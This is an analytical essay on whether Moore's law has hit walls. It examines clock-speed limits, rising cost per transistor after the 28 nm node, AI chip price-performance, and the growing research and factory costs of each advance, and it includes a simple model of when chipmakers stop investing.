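On the broader measure, the industry has done very well. The largest server chip that AMD launched in July 2026 has 256 cores, and its family reaches speeds above 5 GHz (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*). Going from the single core of the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 to 256 cores took eight doublings, or one every 2.7 years, which is the pace at which clock speed used to rise. The comparison favors the industry because it sets a large, expensive server chip against a desktop one. Still, a company with enough parallel work has lost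 little or nothing because of the limit on clock speed.

The catch is in the words "parallel work". Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a program that programmers can't divide limits the benefit of extra processors. If they can spread a fraction p of the running time evenly over n cores, and the rest has to run on a single core, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

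Suppose programmers can divide 90% of a program's work among cores. On 256 cores the speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/256), or about 9.7. With more cores, it gets closer to 10 but never reaches it. Raising the clock speed 256-fold would have made the whole program 256 times faster, as long as memory kept up. To get half that speedup from 256 cores, programmers would have to reduce the indivisible part to less than 0.4% of the running time.

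Amdahl's law assumes that people run the same program on the same data however many cores they have. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more cores usually take on larger problems. The part of the work that can't be split among cores often stays about the same size as the problem grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. A website with 256 times as many visitors can use 256 cores almost fully, because each visitor's request is a separate job. Gustafson's argument is useful to people who want to do more work in the same time, but less so to those who want the same work done sooner.

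Adding cores did not restore the earlier growth in single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor gets through one sequence of instructions. Gelsinger put the 1990s gain in processor performance at 75-fold, or about 54% a year. John Hennessy and David Patterson, in their 2017 textbook *Computer Architecture*, gave a similar rate of 52% a year from 1986 to 2003. The rate then fell to 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that. At the earlier rate, performance would have grown about 66-fold in the decade after 2003. By their figures it grew less than sevenfold, and even this may be too high, because some of the later test results came from software that automatically spread the work over several cores.

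A sevenfold gain in ten years is still large for processors whose clocks had barely sped up. By the half-rate rule, the slowdown between 2003 and 2011 only just counts as a wall, though the later slowdown clearly does. Designers got these gains by having each core do more per cycle. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) examined test results for 9,161 processors from 2017 to 2024 and found that performance was still rising. It suggests three possible causes: larger caches, faster transfers from memory and better prediction of which instructions a program will need next. Hennessy, however, writes in his slides for Stanford University that CPUs "flatlined" in about 2012.

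A 10 GHz processor would have spent much of its time idle anyway in programs that often need data from main memory. Gelsinger observed that the time needed to fetch that data had stayed almost constant while clock speed rose 50-fold, so a processor could have carried out hundreds of instructions during one fetch. Fetch time improved only 1.3-fold between 1999 and 2017, while memory capacity grew 128-fold, according to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University.

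Extra cores have restored the old pace of improvement for web servers, computer graphics, video processing and the training of AI models, all of which involve many calculations that don't depend on one another. Programmers had to adapt their software to use the extra cores, since a program written for one core gains little from the others. The old pace has not returned for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Weather forecasters, for example, can give each core its own patch of the atmosphere, but they can't calculate Wednesday's weather until they have finished Tuesday's.

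## Cost per transistor: a wall in money

After clock speed stalled, transistors kept getting cheaper for most of another decade, so chipmakers could afford to put more cores on each chip. Moore's law began as a claim about cost, so an end to this trend would undermine it more than the stall in clock speed did. It would also be harder to detect, because processor speeds are public but chipmakers keep their costs secret.

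They make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they cut up at the end. The cost of one working transistor is

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (usable area × density × yield)

where yield is the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and has 60,000 square millimetres of usable area, with 50 million transistors on each square millimetre, and 80% of the chips work. That gives 2.4 trillion working transistors at $4.17 per billion. On the next node, density is 1.6 times as high, but the wafer also costs 1.6 times as much. The maker now gets 3.84 trillion working transistors for $16,000, which is still $4.17 per billion. Density has risen by 60% and nobody has saved anything. If only 60% of the chips work at first, a billion transistors cost $5.56, a third more than on the old node.

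For decades, rising wafer costs did little to slow the fall in cost per transistor. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), by the economist Kenneth Flamm, a new node arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly. Cost per transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year. When new nodes began to arrive every two years, the same arithmetic gave a fall of almost 30% a year.

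Larger wafers did much to keep the cost per transistor down. Silicon became more expensive to process at each node, but every so often the industry moved to a bigger wafer, which sharply cut the cost per unit of area. The last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected 450 mm wafers, with 2.25 times the area, to arrive with the 22 nm node, but they never did.

### Why wafer costs rose faster after 28 nm

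By the 28 nm node, chipmakers were using 193 nm light and the largest practical lenses, and k, the remaining factor in the lithography formula, was close to its physical minimum for a single exposure. They could print dense lines about 40 nm wide, but not much finer. To print finer lines with the same light, they had to split a layer into two or more patterns and print them one after another, so each wafer went through the same expensive machines more often. *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014) reproduced a chart from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries showing how much this double patterning added to costs.

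Flat transistors also leaked too much current at these sizes. Makers replaced them with FinFETs, in which the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. This reduces leakage but takes more manufacturing steps. At 2 nm, TSMC has switched to stacked sheets with the gate all the way around. Newer lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and can print in one exposure what used to take several, but each costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

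### The case that costs stopped falling

The consultancy McKinsey suggested in 2013 that reductions in cost per transistor would flatten below 28 nm. In March 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, declared 28 nm the last node of Moore's law. He wrote that chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors but could not make them cheaper. Or-Bach (2014) reasoned that the 28 nm process was already mature, that nothing known about the next two nodes pointed to a significantly lower cost per transistor, and that memory and analogue circuits shrank so little that most complete chips would cost more. His warning was unusually good because it named the metric, the date and the threshold. According to Design & Reuse's *28 nm* (2014), most forecasters at the time predicted that Moore's law would end at 7 nm, in 2020.

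That same month Jones (2014), in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road*, gave similar estimates. Handel Jones runs International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy that models chip costs. He expected the cost per gate (here, a small logic circuit made of a few transistors) to be higher at 20 nm and at 16/14 nm than at 28 nm. Or-Bach (2016), in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm*, reported that IBS still predicted an increase with each generation.

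Samsung agreed. In *Samsung Describes Road to 14nm*, Kelvin Low, who marketed the company's manufacturing services, told Lipsky (2015) that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising. In 2016 Samsung showed a chart in which 28 nm had the lowest cost per transistor of any node. The company had just become the second to ship 14 nm FinFET chips, so it was admitting a drawback in its own best product.

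Flamm adds that Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay others to make them, complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling or were falling more slowly. Customers have an obvious reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD also skipped the 20 nm node for their graphics chips and waited five years to move from 28 nm to 16/14 nm. That delay would have cost them money if the new transistors had been cheaper.

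In December 2023 Milind Shah of Google told a course for chip engineers that transistor cost, which used to fall 30% with each generation, had been flat since 28 nm. Transistor cost falls 30% when density doubles and the wafer costs 40% more. Or-Bach reported Shah's statement as confirmation of his own claim. Shah's graph showed the cost of 100 million gates relative to 28 nm, and Tom's Hardware interpreted the trend as flat or even rising.

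Price figures for the newest node depend on leaks. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives two accounts of TSMC's wafer prices. Both put a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000, a figure TrendForce repeated in 2026. A 3 nm wafer is $25,000 to $27,000 in the first account, from TechNode (2025), and about $20,000 in the second. TSMC says a typical chip is about 15% denser at 2 nm, so the price per transistor has hardly changed if the first account is right and has risen by about 30% if the second is.

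Comparing 2 nm with 5 nm avoids the disputed figure. A 2 nm wafer costs about twice as much as a 5 nm wafer, according to *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* (Tom's Hardware). By TSMC's figures, a typical 2 nm chip is about 1.5 times as dense. The price per transistor has therefore risen by about a third over two generations.

The best estimate of cost, as opposed to price, is probably the model in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026). It estimates that a billion transistors in a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's 5 nm process and will cost about $11 on the coming 1.6 nm process, within a wide range from the high single digits to the low teens. Bajarin is more confident about the direction of the trend than about the exact figures, and thinks cost per transistor was roughly flat through 3 nm and has only now started to rise.

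### Objections

Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM gave the best early reply in a conference keynote, which *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) summarizes. Yeric pointed out that all the graphs of rising costs came from a single IBS report, which was based on a model. Many people were showing each other the same estimate, so, as with the lithography forecasts, the number of experts who agreed was a poor guide to how much evidence they had.

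Yeric also thought that people put too much weight on early data from new nodes. Yields improve as makers gain experience, and he expected the next lithography machines to be 50% faster. Cost per transistor also depends on how many chips are sold. On his graphs, it kept falling for a product that sold 100 million units, but was much flatter for one that sold 300,000. Design costs explain a lot of the difference. Flamm cites an estimate of $270 million for designing an advanced chip at 16/14 nm, which comes to $2.70 per chip for the first product and $900 for the second. Some of the early graphs probably included such fixed costs and others didn't, so two honest analysts could disagree about whether transistors were getting cheaper.

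Several of the sources that reported a cost wall had a commercial interest in the claim. Or-Bach's company develops ways of stacking circuits, an alternative to shrinking them. IBS presented its 2016 estimates at an event promoting a cheaper type of 28 nm chip, which Samsung also offered. These interests don't make the claim wrong, and Intel, the main source for the opposite view, had an interest in reassuring its investors.

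In 2015 Intel showed investors figures in which its cost per transistor was still falling. Processing a square millimetre of silicon cost about 2.5 times as much at 14 nm as at 130 nm, but each transistor took up so much less area that its cost had fallen by 89% in 12 years, or about 17% a year. The fall had sped up at 14 nm. An earlier version of Flamm (2018) compared these figures with ones Intel had shown investors in 2012. Between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, cost per transistor fell ninefold in the 2012 presentation and less than fourfold in the 2015 one. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting the transistors on real chips to using a theoretical measure of density. That change could explain part of the acceleration at 14 nm.

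Intel could still have been right about itself. It made enormous numbers of similar chips in its own factories, and Flamm considers such economies of scale a plausible reason why its costs fell while other companies' didn't.

The most serious problem with the recent figures is that they are prices, not costs. AI companies' demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, which gives manufacturers more power to raise prices (Wang, 2026, *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices*). *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (TechNode, 2026) reports an expected increase on a node that has been in production for years. Such an increase makes 2 nm look better by comparison, although the technology hasn't changed. According to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, TSMC plans to charge 10% more in 2027, even for old processes, and says the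 increase is "not opportunistic". Prices can also understate costs. The Japanese newcomer Rapidus intends to sell 2 nm-class wafers for about $20,000 in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC*), but a company trying to win its first customers may be willing to lose money on them.

### Testing the claim with other data

Flamm's study is valuable because most of its evidence is independent of IBS. He reasoned that if manufacturing costs had stopped falling quickly, the prices of mass-produced chips should reflect that, so he collected price indexes from several countries. The memory figures below are Korean export prices and the processor figures are American producer prices.

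| Type of chip | Earlier yearly change in price | Later yearly change in price |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | −38% (2005–2011) | +2% (2011–2016) |
| Flash memory | −27% (2005–2011) | −13% (2011–2016) |
| Microprocessors | −51% (1995–1999) | −3% (2011–2015) |

All three slowed sharply at about the right time. Flamm also built his own index from Intel's price lists, adjusting for features such as clock speed, cores and memory. It fell by only about 3% a year between 2010 and 2014. Another study had found that quality-adjusted prices of Intel's processors were still falling as fast as ever, but Flamm concluded that its statistical model had probably left out chip features that affect the price.

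But these are also prices, not costs, and competition was weak. Three companies sold more than 80% of the world's DRAM by 2011, and Intel dominated desktop processors. Flamm acknowledges that either costs were falling more slowly, or companies were passing on less of the saving, or both. Memory makers also had separate problems with DRAM capacitors and shrinking flash cells, so their prices are only indirect evidence about logic at 28 nm. I would put more weight on the timing of new nodes, which market power can't distort so easily.

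By 2014 Intel had been introducing a node every two years for well over a decade, but its 10 nm processors didn't arrive until late 2019. In 2015 it had projected that 10 nm would cut cost per transistor by 41%. Spread over two years, that is a fall of 23% a year, in line with the earlier trend, but over five years it is only 10% a year. Under the half-rate rule, a trend of 21% to 30% a year has hit a wall if it slows to less than about 11% to 16%, so cost per transistor hit a wall after 2014 even on Intel's optimistic figures. For companies that buy from TSMC or Samsung, the wall seems to have come at 28 nm, though the evidence supports roughly flat costs since then better than the steady increases that IBS predicted.

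Colvin mocked experts who predicted that Moore's law would end at 28 nm. Transistor density kept increasing past 28 nm, but Or-Bach, Samsung and Shah all say that the cost per transistor stopped falling there.

### Hutcheson changes his mind

G. Dan Hutcheson, the analyst who claimed a 38:0 record against people who predicted a wall, had said what would count as one. In 1996 he and his father wrote in Scientific American that a permanent rise in the cost per bit would probably force chip companies to change how they did business. About 21 years later, according to Chip History, he noted that this still hadn't happened, and that factories costing ten times as much as in 1996 had created "no economic barrier".

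Hutcheson had championed Moore's law for more than 40 years when he declared it dead on cost grounds in October 2025. He blamed increasingly complex manufacturing for making the cost of a wafer grow faster than the number of transistors on it. His employer sells detailed models of wafer costs, such as the one behind TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), so he probably had better estimates than most people, though they were still estimates. He also risked his reputation by changing his mind.

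He immediately proposed a new Moore's law, in which smaller transistors and better materials make chips more valuable instead of cheaper. Customers seem to accept this. He noted that high-performance computing, largely AI and data centres, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

### Cheaper computation from transistors that aren't cheaper

The strongest reply to Or-Bach is that people who buy AI chips want computation, however many transistors it takes, and the price of computation has kept falling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The price of a unit of computation therefore falls by about a third each year, slightly faster than cost per transistor fell in the best years of Moore's law.

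The estimate has a 90% range of 36% to 66%, and growth was uneven. Epoch AI found almost none until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the trend since 2023 largely reflects one change of chip generation. But a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year for nine years. Both comparisons use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

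Transistors account for a small part of the price these buyers pay. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion of them, made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. At Bajarin's figure of $5.40 per billion, they cost about $430, while Epoch AI puts the chip's 2023 price at $30,000. The rest goes on memory, packaging, design and Nvidia's profit. If the cost per transistor doubled, the price would need to rise by less than 2% to cover it.

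The performance gain came mostly from getting more computation out of each transistor. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated that a single chip became about 5,000 times faster at running AI models between 2012 and 2024. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) divides the gain roughly as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Less precise numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
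| Instructions that do many calculations at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| More silicon per chip | 2 |

These factors multiply to 4,800. Manufacturing contributed a factor of three in 12 years, or just under 10% a year. Dally's breakdown may understate manufacturing's contribution, because the circuits behind the other gains are made of transistors, and Nvidia's largest chip went from about 7 billion of them to 208 billion over the same period.

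Much of the rest can be gained only once. A circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is far smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a chip. Going from 32 bits to 8 made chips 16 times faster, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), and going from 8 to 4 doubled that. Designers can halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed again, lower precision can make chips another four times faster at most, and models may lose too much accuracy before then.

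Specialized instructions have less energy left to save. By Dally's figures, a simple multiply-and-add used 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the arithmetic and about 30 for fetching the instruction and the data, so 95% of the energy was overhead. One of Nvidia's matrix instructions uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. Overhead is now about 16% of the total, which is the most that eliminating it could save.

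Lower precision doesn't explain the whole trend, though. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. The 49% a year already reflects this adjustment. Part of it may still be a one-off, because it includes gains from specialized circuits and from a shift in spending towards chips with lower profit margins. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, mainly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers. Competition could pass some of that saving on to other buyers, but profit margins can't shrink indefinitely.

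Dally expected another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from skipping more zeros, better number formats and moving data less. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold in the previous 12 years, or about 81% a year, and at that pace a tenfold gain would last about four years, until late 2028. He didn't present the tenfold gain as a limit, and engineers may find more. He also expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialized models rather than from chips.

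That last source may matter most to people who pay for AI. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips that improve by a factor of 1.5 a year account for only about a sixth to a quarter of that decline on a logarithmic scale.

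## The rising price of getting past each wall

In a list of fallen walls, an obstacle that a few dozen engineers removed in the 1970s counts the same as one that occupied several of the world's largest companies for more than a decade. If every wall costs more than the last, a long run of successes shows only that somebody could afford to get past the earlier ones.

### The research behind each doubling

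Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this cost in researchers. The four economists started from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a trend growing at a fixed rate, research productivity would be constant, as many models of economic growth assume.

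Bloom and colleagues took their growth rate from Moore's law. Doubling every two years is 35% a year with continuous compounding, and they treated this rate as constant from 1971. They refer to the density of chips, but their graph shows the number of transistors per chip, which grew faster. The mix-up doesn't affect their result much, because any constant growth rate cancels out when they compare two years. If growth slowed, research productivity fell by more than they found.

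The number of researchers was harder to measure, since companies publish their research spending but seldom how many researchers they employ. Bloom and colleagues added up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the effective number of researchers, meaning how many such people the money could have hired, even if some of it was spent on equipment.

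In an example with invented numbers, an industry spends $100 million a year on research when a researcher earns $10,000 a year, so it has 10,000 effective researchers. Decades later it spends $18 billion a year and a researcher earns $100,000, so it has 180,000. Spending has risen 180-fold, but the effective number of researchers has risen only 18-fold. If the industry's product still improves at the same rate, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

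Bloom and colleagues also found an 18-fold rise in research effort for chips, and the version they published in 2020 reports the same figure. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Those 43 years contain between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before, an increase an engineer might hardly notice from one generation to the next.

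### Which companies count

The factor of 18 depends on whose research goes into the total. Bloom and colleagues tried several alternatives.

| Research included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Each firm's research, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% |
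| All research by specialist chip firms, with half weight for conglomerates and newer memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figure is misleading because much of the 347-fold rise reflects a start-up growing into the industry's leader. In 1971, Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

A post on the blog Nintil examines whether Intel, which dominated research spending in later years, had simply become worse at research. Intel's spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 while AMD's rose 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. But AMD only designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, so the post repeats the calculation for TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on making transistors smaller rather than on designing processors. Their spending rose about 15-fold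 between 1995 and 2015, or eightfold after dividing by wages.

Nintil concluded that the original result stands, and compared this figure with the eightfold fall in the table. The fall at TSMC was much steeper, at about 10% a year, because it took 20 years instead of 43. But the company was still young in 1995, so its figures have the same problem as Intel's, to a lesser degree.

Another objection is that chip research has goals besides fitting in more transistors, such as saving power. Matt Clancy accepts this in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, but points out that for research to be as productive as in the early 1970s, the share of it aimed at transistor counts would have to have fallen from 100% to about 5%. The share of Intel's patents that concerned semiconductors did fall, from 75% in 1970 to 8% by 2010, but the estimate that uses patent weights to allow for such changes still shows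 an eightfold fall in research productivity.

Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues tested the case in which output rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, which would reduce the 18-fold fall in research productivity to about ninefold (18^0.75 ≈ 8.7). The exact figure is uncertain, and DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, quoted an early draft that put it above 25-fold. But none of these corrections comes close to making research productivity constant.

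### Whether constant growth is the right yardstick

DeLong's more basic objection was that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal and then be surprised that it takes more people. In 1971 a doubling meant adding 2,300 transistors to a chip. After 21.5 more doublings, it meant adding about three million times as many. If that took 18 times as many researchers, research productivity, measured as transistors added per researcher, rose about 165,000-fold.

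Clancy illustrates the objection with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% a year when they have ten recipes and by only 1% when they have 100, even though inventing a recipe has not become harder.

Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Clancy adds that the growth models they were testing take better tools into account. Researchers today have much better computers and instruments than researchers in 1971, so the same number of people should be able to make larger absolute gains each year. In the models, tools improve just enough for a constant number of people to sustain exponential growth. In the chip industry, tools improved enormously, but companies still needed 18 times the research effort to sustain it.

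Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, thinks we should have expected constant progress from exponentially growing effort. Newer evidence also suggests that exponential growth is the wrong baseline for the economy as a whole. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon find that American productivity, like the recipe collection, grows by amounts that don't depend on its current level. Transistor counts, however, clearly did grow exponentially.

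DeLong's objection is a good reason not to conclude that chip engineers have become worse at their jobs. But it doesn't help people who cite Moore's law to show that walls fall, because sustaining that exponential trend required exponentially more effort. Chad Jones, one of the four economists behind the original study, says in *How I Work and Other Random Points* (2023) that it requires doubling research input every decade. His slides show that the number of researchers in the world grew by only 3% a year between 2003 and 2018. If chip research kept growing at 6.8%, its share of the world's researchers would double roughly every 18 years, which could continue for a long time from a low base but not indefinitely.

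In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth without observing them. Using patents as a more direct measure, they found that American firms produced more patents per dollar of research in 2017 than in 1977. When a firm raised its research budget by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% at the end. An essay in Asterisk about an earlier version of their paper reports that breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, and argues that firms find as many good ideas as ever but have more trouble turning them into sales.

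This explanation may work for the economy, but it fits chips badly. Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips by the transistor counts of products already on the market, so weak sales of good inventions can't account for the fall. The patent evidence also comes mostly from other industries, since manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73% to 12% over the period. Both studies could be right about chips. If each invention costs no more than it used to, but doubling the transistor count takes 18 times as many inventions, the doubling still costs 18 times as much.

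### Factories, lithography machines and the companies that can afford them

Once the research is done, a chipmaker has to build a factory. Under Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In a blog post on the future of processors, Silvano Gai put the cost at around $10 billion in about 2020. He thought a shortage of capital might limit growth even before Moore's law ended for other reasons.

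Factory costs have kept rising, but more slowly than Rock's law predicted. Doubling every four years from 1996 would have made factories 38 times as expensive by 2017, but Hutcheson noted a tenfold rise over that period, which means costs doubled about every six years. Handel Jones's consultancy IBS estimated in 2023 that a factory for 2 nm chips would cost about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for a 3 nm factory of the same capacity. TSMC began mass production on these two nodes three years apart, so the increase is about 12% a year, which also doubles the cost in about six years. Anyone who used Rock's law in 1996 to predict when factories would become unaffordable would have chosen too early a date.

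Removing one obstacle can take many years, as it did with chipmaking machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Intel and several American national laboratories began a joint programme in 1997, and its backers hoped to have the machines in factories by the mid-2000s. In 2012, with the work still unfinished, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put about €1.4 billion into research at ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines, and to buy up to 23% of its shares for a further €3.9 billion. Samsung and TSMC began using the machines in mass production in 2018 and 2019. This counts as one fallen wall, but it fell more than ten years late, and customers had to help pay for the supplier's research.

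ASML's newest lithography machine has a larger numerical aperture and prints finer lines, but it costs about $380 million, nearly twice as much as the standard machine. Intel bought the first one. Kevin Zhang of TSMC said in 2024 that he liked the technology but not the price, and in 2025 TSMC confirmed that it would make its A14 node, planned for 2028, without the new machine. The machine works and TSMC can afford it, but TSMC had a cheaper way to print the same chips.

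Chipmakers also declined to pay for 450 mm wafers. Larger wafers are physically possible, but toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory for a handful of customers. Flamm considers it highly uncertain whether anyone will ever introduce 450 mm wafers.

Fewer chipmakers can afford each new node. About 25 companies made chips at or near the leading edge in 2002, when 130 nm was new. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do, though Rapidus hopes to join them with help from the Japanese government, and SMIC in China is some way behind. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process for financial rather than technical reasons, and Taiwan's UMC decided not to go beyond 14 nm.

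The wall stopped those two companies. Their decisions don't appear in the history of Moore's law because that history follows whichever company is in front, which is another case of survivorship bias, this time within a single industry. Most of the companies making leading chips in 2002 have since reached a node they couldn't justify paying for, yet people still describe the industry's record as unbroken.

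### A model of when companies stop paying

In a column for VoxEU, Bloom and his co-authors compare ideas to oil. Geologists repeatedly forecast that oil production would peak, then were surprised by new deep-sea and shale deposits. But the newer oil cost more to extract, so the question was both how much oil was left and how much people would pay for it. The same reasoning gives a simple model of a technology wall.

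Suppose a company is considering the next step, such as a new process node. The step costs C, works with probability p, and is worth V in extra profit if it works. The company goes ahead only if

p × V > C

Now suppose V is proportional to the company's revenue, since a better process is worth more to a company that sells more chips. What matters then is the cost of a step as a share of revenue. The numbers that follow are illustrative. A step costs 5% of a year's revenue today, its cost doubles every four years (19% a year), and revenue grows by 10% a year. After t years, a step costs this share of revenue:

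5% × 2^(t/4) / 1.1^t

The share reaches 50% after about 30 years. If p × V is also equal to 50% of revenue, the company stops there.

Suppose a new step is due every three years. The company takes the first at the start and the tenth in year 27, when a step costs 41% of revenue, and all ten work. The eleventh would cost 52%, so nobody tries it, even though the engineers know how. If critics predicted before every step that the company would get no further, their first ten predictions were wrong. Laplace's rule would give the eleventh a 1/12 chance, or 8%, of being right, but in this model it is certain to be right. Anyone who reads the company's accounts can see the stop approaching for decades, although the run of successes gives no sign of it.

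The date depends heavily on the two growth rates. This table shows how many years the cost of a step takes to rise from 5% to 50% of revenue.

| Revenue growth per year | Step cost doubles every 4 years | Step cost doubles every 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 35 |
| 10% | 30 | 114 |
| 15% | 69 | never |
| 20% | never | never |

If revenue grows faster than the cost of a step, getting past each wall becomes easier to afford than the last. The six-year column is closer to the recent history of factory costs, so a pessimist who relies on Rock's law should explain why costs would start rising faster.

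In the model, the timing of the stop also depends on the number of companies. If several equal companies share the industry's revenue and each pays the full cost of a step, halving their number doubles each survivor's revenue. With the original growth rates, that postpones the stop by about nine years. Going from 25 companies to three postpones it by about 27 years. Going from three to one would add another 14, the most that further consolidation could add. Some of the industry's past success may therefore have come from consolidation, which is nearly complete.

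Real companies would probably not stop as abruptly as this one. They could wait longer between steps to let revenue catch up, and the trend would slow instead of ending. Economic walls are also hard to tell apart from physical ones. *Below the Surface* (2026) gives Moore's law as an example, with physical limits and rising unit costs operating together. Features close to the size of atoms are expensive to print because they are so small, so a company may give up for financial reasons well before it reaches the physical limit. Airspeed also stalled partly for economic reasons.

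### Growing demand and money from AI

So far revenue has kept up with costs, at least at the leading company. TSMC's revenue rose from about $25 billion in 2014 to about $122 billion in 2025, or 15% a year. Its spending on factories and equipment more than quadrupled over the same period, but fell from about 38% of revenue to about 33%. Under the model, that share should rise as a company approaches an economic wall. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion that year.

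Much of the recent growth comes from AI, which has also brought money to TSMC's competitors. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, mainly for AI. In September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Intel had warned investors in July that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next major process, and later nodes if it couldn't find a large outside customer. Without new demand, the number of leading companies could have fallen to two even though the engineering was still going well.

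Some of TSMC's growth came from winning business from rivals and some from higher prices, rather than from new demand. TSMC can't keep taking customers from rivals once there are hardly any rivals left. The reliance on AI also complicates the argument from Moore's law. If chipmakers can afford their next steps only because AI companies keep buying, continued progress in chips depends partly on continued investment in AI, so it is not an independent reason to expect AI to keep improving.

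Bloom and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because effort there grew so fast, and effort grew because better chips were worth so much. They describe diminishing returns with this formula, where A is the level of the technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

The larger β is, the more each advance adds to the difficulty of the next. A grows at a constant rate only if research effort, S, grows β times as fast as A. For chips, research effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the American economy it is 3.4, and for corn it is between 4.5 and 7.2. By this measure, chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the cases with a comparable figure, apart from one estimate for cotton.

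A β of 0.2 also suggests that progress would slow gradually if research funding stopped growing. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), so the doubling time would rise from two years to four after five doublings. Under the half-rate rule, this slowdown would eventually count as a wall. However, the estimate comes from 1971 to 2014, and β could be much higher as transistor features approach the size of an atom.

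### Cheaper research

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas require ever more effort, but argues that people also get better at finding them and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Chipmaking has long benefited in this way. Flamm describes a loop in which cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next generation of chips. The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured happened despite that help.

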